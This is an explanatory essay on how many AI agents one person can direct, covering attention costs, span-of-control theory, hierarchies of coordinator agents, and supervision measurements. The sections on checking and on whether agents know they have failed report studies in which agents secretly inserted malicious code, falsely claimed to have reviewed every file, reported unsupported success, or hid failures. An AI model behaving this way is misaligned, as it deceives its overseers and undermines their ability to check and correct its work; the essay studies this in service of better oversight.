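Whether attention grows more slowly than the length of a run is the main question in *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026), which argues that in most work it does not. Liang treats a task as a series of E decisions. A share of them, ν, are novel, which means that the agent cannot predict what the person wants. The person has to specify these decisions. The person also has to check the results, correct errors and divide the task into parts, at a cost per decision of c_v, c_c and c_d. The total human effort is:

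H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

If the novel share stays the same, a task with twice as many decisions takes twice as much human effort. In the example above, a four-hour run would then need 48 minutes of attention, and the director could still handle only six agents. Using a better agent can widen the span because each decision takes less human effort, but assigning longer tasks of the same kind does not widen it.

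Liang supports the model with simulations in which random numbers determined which decisions were novel and which the agent got wrong. No people or real agents took part. The table shows the effort per decision on tasks of 5,000 decisions, where 1 is the effort of specifying one decision.

| Simulated agent | Novel share | Effort per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10% | 0.38 |
| Ordinary | 30% | 0.84 |
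| Ordinary | 80% | 1.99 |
| More capable | 30% | 0.36 |

The same numbers follow from a short calculation. With 30% novel decisions, specifying takes 0.30 units and checking takes 0.05. The ordinary agent gets 70% of the novel decisions and 5% of the routine ones wrong, or 24.5% overall. Each error takes 2 units to correct, which adds 0.49 and brings the total to 0.84. The simulations therefore confirm the arithmetic but do not test whether real work behaves this way. Liang calls the linear growth "essentially bookkeeping" because it follows from the assumptions.

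The more capable agent makes fewer errors and catches most of them itself, which cuts the effort by more than half. But specification accounts for 0.30 of the remaining 0.36. Even a perfect agent would need the specification, because it could not otherwise know what the person wants. The novel share therefore limits the gain from better agents, much as the indivisible share limits the gain from more workers in Amdahl's law.

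With Liang's values, harder work can also cancel an improvement. If the director's time per run fell in proportion to the effort per decision, which drops from 0.84 to 0.36, it would go from 6 minutes to about 2.6, and the span would rise from 6 to 12. But if the director then gave the better agent work that was 80% novel, the effort would rise to 0.92 and the span would fall to between 5 and 6. A novel share of about 73% would be enough to cancel the whole gain.

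The assumption most open to doubt is that the novel share stays constant as tasks grow. Liang names several ways in which it, or the costs of supervision, could fall:

- One decision at the top may settle many others below it.
- Automatic tests may check a large result with almost no human effort.
- An agent that learned the person's preferences during a task would need fewer and fewer instructions.

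Liang thinks the model is most likely to fail because of this kind of learning, but would count it only if the agent's general abilities improved during the task. A weaker form may be enough to matter. If a director explains once how the program should handle missing data, the agent doesn't need to ask about it again, as long as the instruction stays in its context or notes.

Liang also cites real results that fit the model, such as a 2025 METR trial in which 16 experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools. But under the model, a high novel share can explain any slowdown and a low one any speed-up, so such results cannot test the model unless researchers measure novelty independently.

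Several directors can share the human effort, but they then have to coordinate with each other. In Liang's calculation for a large task, the fastest team has 100 people without AI and about 18 with agents that make each person ten times as productive. Liang attributes the fall partly to the greater volume of output that the team has to combine. If combining that output took no extra effort, the same formula would give 32 people, so most of the fall comes from having less human work to share.

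### How many agents people run

The largest set of measurements comes from OpenAI's records of its coding agent, Codex. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) counted how many Codex agents each user had working at once during a week in June 2026. Agents counted as simultaneous if they overlapped for at least 30 seconds.

| Users | Never more than one agent at a time |
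|---|---|
| Individual accounts | 63.9% |
| Companies and other organisations | 67.4% |
| OpenAI's own staff | 10.7% |

Most users outside OpenAI who ran agents in parallel never ran more than two at once. At OpenAI, 28.6% of users ran five or more at once. OpenAI's staff know the models well and have no usage limits, so their use is better evidence of what is possible than of what is typical.

These figures record each user's busiest moment of the week, not a normal working day. Total running time better reflects sustained use. The median OpenAI employee had agents working for 2.5 hours on 11 June. The heaviest 1% recently averaged about 71 hours or more a day, the equivalent of about three agents working around the clock. The records do not show how well users directed their agents, or whether a user with five agents got more useful work done than a user with two.

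Most other figures are self-reported by developers. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 researchers and developers at Microsoft for *ParallelPilot*, and eight usually ran three agents at once. Individual maximums ranged from three to eight, except for one person who sent small, isolated problems to 20 agents in the cloud. A developer with five or six agents was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine or trying to redirect". Someone who had reached the limit of fan-out would be this busy, with no time left for another agent.

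Practitioners' reports of running four or five agents, like mempko's setup with four, also come from people who like working this way and have chosen to talk about it. Long and colleagues invited developers with extensive experience of running more than two agents, so even their typical figure of three is probably high for developers in general.

They also ran an experiment with 16 developers, most of them fairly new to parallel agents. Each had 20 minutes for six small programming jobs with ordinary tools, and another 20 minutes for six similar jobs with ParallelPilot, a program that suggests which jobs can run at the same time, keeps a summary of each agent's work and shows which agents are waiting for an answer.

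| Average per developer | Ordinary tools | ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Jobs completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Jobs completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Agents they would be comfortable supervising | 2.56 | 4.00 |

The same people could thus direct about one more agent with better tools, so the limit depends on the tools as well as on the person and the agents. The result also fits the drone experiment, where unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting. Developers in the interviews said they most often missed agents' questions and errors.

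ParallelPilot did not make the developers feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents. The developers also did not have to review or merge the code, which is normally part of a director's work. If they had, they might have managed fewer agents, with or without the program.

Neither this experiment nor the OpenAI study measured how many mistakes people overlooked as the number of agents rose. For now, the best evidence on that comes from studies of robots, such as Crandall and Cummings's, in which robots were left behind in the maze.

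In April 2025, Microsoft's Work Trend Index recommended that companies work out a "human-agent ratio" by asking how many agents each role or task needs and how many people must guide them. A company with too few agents wastes capacity, while one with too many overwhelms the people who make the decisions. The ratio is a planning aid, not a measured limit, and it doesn't show the two times that determine it. A person directing 20 agents on small, isolated problems can be less busy than a colleague directing three on difficult ones.

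### Correcting and checking

Agents seldom ask for help when they need it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a study of records of real programming sessions, found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of its turns, where a turn is the work it does between two messages from the user. Users often interrupted it, and even more often corrected it after it had finished. A display that shows which agents are waiting for an answer will therefore miss many occasions when a director should step in, because the agent has not detected its mistake.

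Turns were also mostly short. Only one in a thousand lasted more than 55 minutes, so four-hour runs were very rare in these sessions. People have since given agents larger jobs. Johnston and colleagues estimated how long each request would take an experienced person, and the share of individual users who made at least one request estimated to take more than eight hours grew almost tenfold in the first half of 2026.

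AI made 91.3% of Google DeepMind's code changes by September 2026, but only 11.9% of proposed changes were fully autonomous, according to figures the laboratory published and the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网) reported in *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026). A person still had to steer or contribute to the other 88.1%. Even some of the fully autonomous changes took a little attention, because the term covers changes the AI made largely alone, with fewer than three rounds of human instruction.

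The two percentages can both be true because an agent can write all the code for a change while a person repeatedly tells it what to do. They do not measure how many agents one engineer can direct, because a change that took three one-line replies counts the same as one that took an afternoon of discussion.

Checking finished work can take more of a director's time than everything else. Long and colleagues cite estimates that a coding agent writes 140 to 200 lines a minute and that a person concentrating can read 20 to 40. At those rates, a person would need five to seven minutes to read one minute of an agent's output. If agents did nothing but write, the formula would give a fan-out of at most 1.2, so a director who read every line would have no time for a second agent.

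Real agents spend much of a run reading files and waiting for tests. But even if an agent wrote code for only 3 minutes of a 30-minute run, its director would need at least 15 minutes to read the result, and so could direct at most 3 agents. Anyone directing more must be leaving some of the code unread or relying on tests.

Long and colleagues describe a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice that the coding agent had secretly inserted malicious code. Of those who saw an explicit warning, 56% accepted the code anyway. Deliberate sabotage is rare and made to look harmless, so people probably catch more of an agent's ordinary errors. Still, a person can always direct more agents by checking their work less, and the number of agents doesn't measure how much checking was done.

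Good automatic tests can reduce checking without this loss, as they did for Carlini. Where no test exists, as in much research, spans should be narrower than in software, although this is inferred from how checking works, not measured.

### Better agents and harder tasks

Robots again provide the clearest evidence on whether one person can direct more workers when those workers are more capable. In *Fan-out*, a 2004 study, Olsen and Wood had eight people use up to 18 simulated robots to find ten targets in a maze as quickly as possible. The simplest robots stopped at every obstacle, others bounced off and tried to continue, and the most capable planned a route around what they could see. The table gives the average number of robots at work in easier and harder mazes.

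| Robot | 22% obstacles | 35% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.84 | 1.46 |
| Bounces off | 3.36 | 2.94 |
| Plans a route | 9.09 | 5.11 |

In the harder mazes, replacing the simplest robots with the most capable ones more than tripled the number that one person could keep busy. The estimated effort per interaction hardly changed. Operators managed more robots because each one worked alone for longer. This is also the main argument that one person will be able to direct more AI agents as the agents improve. Agents that make fewer errors should also need less correction.

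Harder mazes offset part of this gain. The fan-out of the most capable robots fell 44% when the share of obstacles rose from 22% to 35%. Even so, an operator could have directed more planning robots in hard mazes (5.11) than bouncing robots in easy ones (3.36).

Whether a director's span widens as agents improve depends on the work the director gives them. If the work stays the same, the span should widen. But once agents can do a job with little help, directors have reason to hand it over completely and spend their time on jobs that still need judgement. The growth in requests worth more than a day's work suggests that many users move on to larger jobs, though larger jobs are not necessarily more novel. If they are, Liang's model predicts that the attention each agent needs will rise again.

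Faster agents can reduce the span of control. When Olsen and Wood made the bouncing robots five times as fast, the average number at work fell from 4.44 to 1.62, because each robot reached its next obstacle sooner. Together, the robots still covered about 80% more ground in the same time, calculated by multiplying the number at work by their speed.

The same can happen in the first example of this section. If a new model finishes the 30-minute run in 10 minutes and still needs 6 minutes of attention, the span falls from 6 agents to fewer than 3. The director still completes ten runs an hour and gets each result sooner. To get more done in an hour, the director has to spend less time on each run or give the agents more to do in it, and neither requires more agents.

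## Directing agents through intermediate layers

A company with more workers than one manager can direct usually appoints more managers. A director of agents can likewise appoint coordinators. Brooks's plan to run a 200-person project through 20 surgeons was a hierarchy of this kind.

With a span of seven, a director can lead seven agents. If those seven are coordinators with seven workers each, the director reaches 49 workers. Another layer of coordinators raises the total to 343 workers and 56 coordinators. In general, k layers with a span of s reach sᵏ workers. A span of seven never requires more than one coordinator for every six workers, however many layers the director adds.

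Luis Garicano's economic theory of such hierarchies is about the problems that workers pass up, and Oliver Williamson's is mainly about the instructions that managers pass down.

### Management by exception

Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014) restate Garicano's 2000 model in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*. In this model, work consists of solving problems, some much more common than others. Each worker meets one problem per unit of time. A worker who knows the solution produces output, and one who doesn't asks someone who knows more, who may have to pass the problem on again. Learning a solution takes effort, so teaching every worker to solve a rare problem is wasteful.

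Garicano proved that in the best arrangement, workers learn the common problems and managers learn the exceptions. Suppose workers could handle a rare fault and only their manager could handle an equally difficult common one. If they swapped these skills, learning would take the same effort and the team would solve just as many problems, but workers would need help less often.

The span follows from the manager's time. Let h be the time it takes to help with one problem, as a fraction of the time a worker spends on one, and let e be the share of problems that workers pass up. A team of n workers then takes up n × e × h of the manager's time. The manager is fully busy when this equals 1, so the span is:

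n = 1/(he)

If h is 0.1 and workers pass up 20% of problems, one manager can support 50 workers. If they pass up 10%, the span doubles to 100.

In the earlier example, an agent runs for 30 minutes and then needs 6 minutes of attention, so h is 0.2. If every run needs the director, the span is 5. The fan-out formula gave 6 because it assumes that an agent stops while the director deals with it, whereas Garicano's workers move on to the next problem. If only one run in five needs the director, the span is 25.

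A layer of coordinators lets the director support still more workers. Suppose workers pass up 20% of problems, coordinators solve three quarters of those, and the remaining 5% reach the director. If h is 0.1, the director can support 200 workers instead of 50. Those workers pass up 40 problems per unit of time, which four coordinators can handle if they take as long per problem as the director does.

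An intermediate layer works only if its coordinators know something that workers don't. In Garicano's best arrangement, different layers have no knowledge in common. A coordinator running on the same model as the workers has no extra general knowledge, but it can still help if its context includes the overall plan or the director's earlier answers. A coordinator running on a stronger model is closer to Garicano's manager.

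### Do agents know when they have failed?

Workers in Garicano's model do not know who can solve an unfamiliar problem, but they know that they cannot. If agents miss some of their failures, the span looks wider than it should. The table shows this for h = 0.1.

| Problems the agent cannot solve | Share of these it passes up | Span | Unreported failures per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | All | 50 | 0 |
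| 10% | All | 100 | 0 |
| 20% | Half | 100 | 10 |
| 20% | A quarter | 200 | 15 |

A director who counts only requests for help cannot tell whether an agent that asks less often is failing less or reporting fewer of its failures.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents ask for help when they need it. Each programming or database task had three to five necessary pieces of information removed or obscured, and agents could get these only by asking a simulated human. Within three attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks with full information, but 39.3% when it had to work out what to ask. On the programming tasks its success fell from 69.1% to 9.4%, and the other three models did worse.

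These drops exaggerate the problem, because one missed question is enough to fail a task. The share of gaps that agents asked about is more informative. It ranged from 14% to 61% in the database tasks, depending on the model, and from 24% to 36% in the programming tasks. When Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model by rewarding well-aimed questions, it asked better ones and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over from one kind of task to the other.

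Agents are also poor judges of finished work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 programming tasks, then asked a second agent running the same model how likely each result was to be correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

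The estimates were hardly higher for successes than for failures, so discounting them all could correct for overconfidence but would give a director little help in deciding which results to check. A coordinator that runs on the same model as its workers and reviews their output is in much the same position as these second agents. Instructing the reviewer to look for bugs helped somewhat, reducing the share of failed attempts that it rated at least 70% likely to succeed from 72% to 45%. With GPT-5.2-Codex, however, this instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad work equally.

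Newer models still misreport what they have done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents on twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, to review sets of files that fitted easily into their contexts. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not look at every file, even though a file counted as seen if the agent had seen a single distinctive line from it. In 80.4% of these incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed in its final report to have reviewed everything or did not mention that it had missed some files.

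When Smyth and colleagues added a layer by requiring agents to use sub-agents, the reviews covered more files, but most of the incomplete ones were still misleading. They also quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5, in which the company acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

Agents' reports of failure seem much more reliable than their reports of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports with records of their work. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion contradicted the record, while all nine reports that the record did not support claimed that the work was complete. A coordinator can therefore usually act on a worker's report of failure but needs independent evidence of success, such as a test that the worker did not write.

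How much work it takes to help an agent also depends on how early the agent hands over the problem. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba. When the AI reached its technical limits and a person took over, chats lasted 19.1% longer than comparable chats that people had handled from the start, with no detectable loss of quality. When customers had already become upset, chats lasted 40.8% longer and human help was much less effective. An agent that keeps trying for too long before asking for help may therefore raise h even as it lowers e.

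### Williamson's control loss

*Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967) examines why firms do not keep growing. It defines control as the share of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. If each layer preserves 90%, two layers preserve 81% and three about 73%.

Williamson based this on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed a text or picture along a chain. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes his account of one in which eighteen people redrew an owl, each copying the previous person's version, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. Reports going up a hierarchy are distorted in the same way as instructions coming down. Williamson thought the distortion would occur even if everybody wanted the same thing, and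 that conflicting aims would make it worse.

The table applies his reasoning to a span of seven. The last column multiplies the number of workers by the share of intent that reaches them.

| Layers | Workers | Coordinators | Intent preserved | Equivalent in fully controlled workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 | 90% | 6 |
| 2 | 49 | 7 | 81% | 40 |
| 3 | 343 | 56 | 73% | 250 |
| 4 | 2,401 | 399 | 66% | 1,575 |

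Each added layer multiplies useful work by 6.3 but multiplies the wage bill by about 7, so each unit of useful work becomes more expensive. Eventually another layer costs more than it earns, which is how Williamson explained the limited size of firms.

Narrower spans give a manager more time for each subordinate, but they require more layers. A director can reach 64 workers through two layers with a span of eight or three layers with a span of four. If each layer preserves 90% of the director's intent, the wider arrangement delivers 81% of it and the narrower one 73%. The narrower one delivers more only if the extra attention raises the share preserved at each layer above 93%.

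Williamson assumed that lower layers do not correct errors made higher up. The economists Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller objected that monitoring could reduce errors. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn replied that no amount of monitoring can make a copy more faithful than the original. Their reply is convincing for a chain in which each person sees only the previous version, but software can put the director's original instructions, word for word, into every agent's context. But somebody still has to turn a general goal into particular tasks, and a coordinator can do this badly even with the exact wording.

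As another safeguard, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that no agent pass on more authority than it received. An agent that misunderstands its instructions can then do less harm, although it still does the wrong work.

### Measurements between agents

Control loss between agents can occur when a coordinator's brief changes the director's goal or omits something the worker needs, or when a worker's report omits something the coordinator should know.

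All of these occurred in an experiment in *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026). It compared single agents that searched the web with teams in which a coordinator had to send each question to another agent on the same model. The questions asked for simple facts, such as the publication years of five books. When the facts were too recent for the models to know from training, single agents answered 75% correctly and the teams 66%, even though the teams' limits allowed up to twice as many searches.

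According to the records, this happened in one case because the coordinator assumed that *The Calamity Club*, a book, was a film and told the worker to look for a film. In another, a worker did not report that it could not open a website that blocks automated visitors, so the coordinator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. A third coordinator decided from memory that the answer it received was wrong and overruled it. Telling workers to report failed searches helped only a little. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may write better briefs.

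A lead agent can ruin a piece of work just by leaving out a detail. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) examined 292 attempts to build AI applications in which a lead agent delegated the programming. In 29 of them (9.9%), the lead agent had a detail that the programming agent needed and never passed it on. One application was supposed to review contracts, which arrived in a data field called "file_data". The brief did not include this name, so the programming agent guessed three other names and the finished application never read the contract. The true rate is probably higher, because the count excludes details that the lead agent passed on too late.

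*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) estimates the loss per layer from records of real agent sessions. About one brief in sixteen led to work that missed its target, so a brief preserved 93.9% of what was intended, on average. Three briefs in a row would preserve 83%, somewhat better than in Williamson's example. The estimate comes mainly from one agent system, and it counts a misdirected worker's output as a total loss even though some of it may be useful.

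He also estimates how much information gets lost on the way up. The number of findings that reach the final answer is:

Cᵏ × μᵏ⁻¹ × N^(1−δ)

Here N is the number of findings the workers make, and k is the number of tiers (one for a single agent, two for a lead agent with sub-agents). C is the share of findings that survive a summary when they don't compete with others, μ is the share of briefs that workers follow correctly, and δ measures how much more is lost when an agent handles many findings. The estimates are C = 0.571, μ = 0.939 and δ = 0.34.

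In this model, giving each sub-agent a small, uncluttered context, a common argument for using sub-agents, does not save any findings. A single agent with 100 findings retains 21% of them after crowding. Ten sub-agents with ten findings each retain 46% of theirs, but the lead agent then retains only 46% of what it receives in their ten summaries, which leaves the same 21%. The second tier also adds losses from another summary and another brief, so the team delivers only 54% as many findings as the single agent.

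The 54% figure is probably too low, because he measured C by checking whether an agent mentioned a search result in its next turn, and an agent may have good reason to ignore a useless result. A sub-agent's report also differs from a single search result.

Layers have two advantages in the same model. First, they keep most errors out of the lead agent's context, which lasts for the whole task. If each item has a 2% chance of being wrong, a lead agent has a 13% chance of reading no errors in 100 findings, but an 82% chance in ten summaries. This assumes that a summary of ten findings is no more likely to contain an error than a single finding, which is doubtful given how often agents misreport their work. Second, long contexts are expensive to reread, so once a task has more than about 400 findings, two tiers deliver more than one tier for the same money.

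He concludes that two or three tiers are best for most tasks, and that even enormous tasks need only a few more. In practice, people use fewer. Only 7.8% of 7,244 recorded sessions with Claude Code and Codex used any sub-agents, and no sub-agent had sub-agents of its own.

### A lead agent for research

In *How we built our multi agent research system* (June 2025), Anthropic published results for Claude Research, a system with a lead agent running on Claude Opus 4 and sub-agents running on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. On Anthropic's own research test, the system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. It did best on questions it could pursue in several independent directions at once, such as finding all the board members of a large group of companies.

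*How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research* reports that the lead agent usually starts three to five sub-agents and that the system uses about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore come from using more tokens, as in the comparisons where a single agent caught up once it had as many.

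This result does not necessarily conflict with the losses that Stojanovska and colleagues found. Their questions required a handful of facts, which one agent could easily look up. A question about hundreds of people can produce more material than fits in one context, in which case delegation may be worth the losses.

### Planners and workers at Cursor

In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026), Wilson Lin describes how Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, tried to coordinate hundreds of agents on one project. At first all agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file, which only one agent could change at a time. Agents held on to the file for too long or forgot to release it, and twenty agents got about as much done as two or three.

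Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected a change only if another agent had altered the file in the meantime. This was more robust, but the agents made small, safe changes and avoided difficult tasks, and none took responsibility for a hard problem as a whole.

The third design gave agents separate roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and could appoint sub-planners for particular areas. Workers each completed one task without coordinating with the others. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. Cursor also tried an integrator, which checked quality and resolved conflicts between workers, but removed it because it held up the work and the workers could resolve conflicts themselves.

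Divided into planners and workers, the agents spent nearly a week building a web browser and wrote more than a million lines of code. In another project, they took over three weeks to move Cursor's own code from one programming framework to another. The result passed the early automated checks but still needed careful review.

These projects show that hundreds of agents can keep working on one codebase, but they are weaker evidence that the code was good or that the hierarchy kept the work going. Lin judged the browser mainly by its size, a screenshot and the agents' continued progress, and did not compare the planners with another arrangement on the same task. Carlini's sixteen agents managed without a planner, but they claimed work using separate files that did not block each other, and his tests gave them a long list of problems to work on. Cursor's first design might also have done better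 with separate claim files and tests that supplied as many problems.

*Towards self-driving codebases* (2026) describes how Cursor later expanded the system to thousands of agents. Building a browser had overwhelmed a single agent. Separate roles for planning, carrying out and evaluating the work improved coordination, but the agents still had trouble staying synchronised and sharing computing resources. In the final design, one root planner divides the job among subplanners, which can direct their own workers.

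### What layers leave to the director

A director with 343 workers and a span of seven deals directly with only seven coordinators. But coordinators can't reliably make decisions that depend on what the director wants. If these decisions are 5% of all problems and each takes the director a tenth of the time a worker spends on a problem, the director can support at most 200 workers under Garicano's formula, regardless of the number of layers. Coordinators that guess the answers can keep more workers busy, but some will build the wrong thing.

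Coordinators can raise this limit by storing the director's answers for other workers who need the same decision. Garicano's model leaves this out because no problem in it comes up twice.

The director still decides whether to accept the result. At the reading speeds that Long and colleagues cite, a person would need about 400 to 800 hours to read the million lines that Cursor's agents wrote in a week. A judge agent, preferably running on a different model from the workers, can do some of this review.

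A director can avoid relying entirely on coordinators' reports by checking some of the workers' results directly. If 10% of the results are faulty, a director who can recognise the faults has a 96% chance of finding at least one in a random sample of 30. The sample can be the same size for 49 workers as for 343. Sampling does not replace a test of the finished product.
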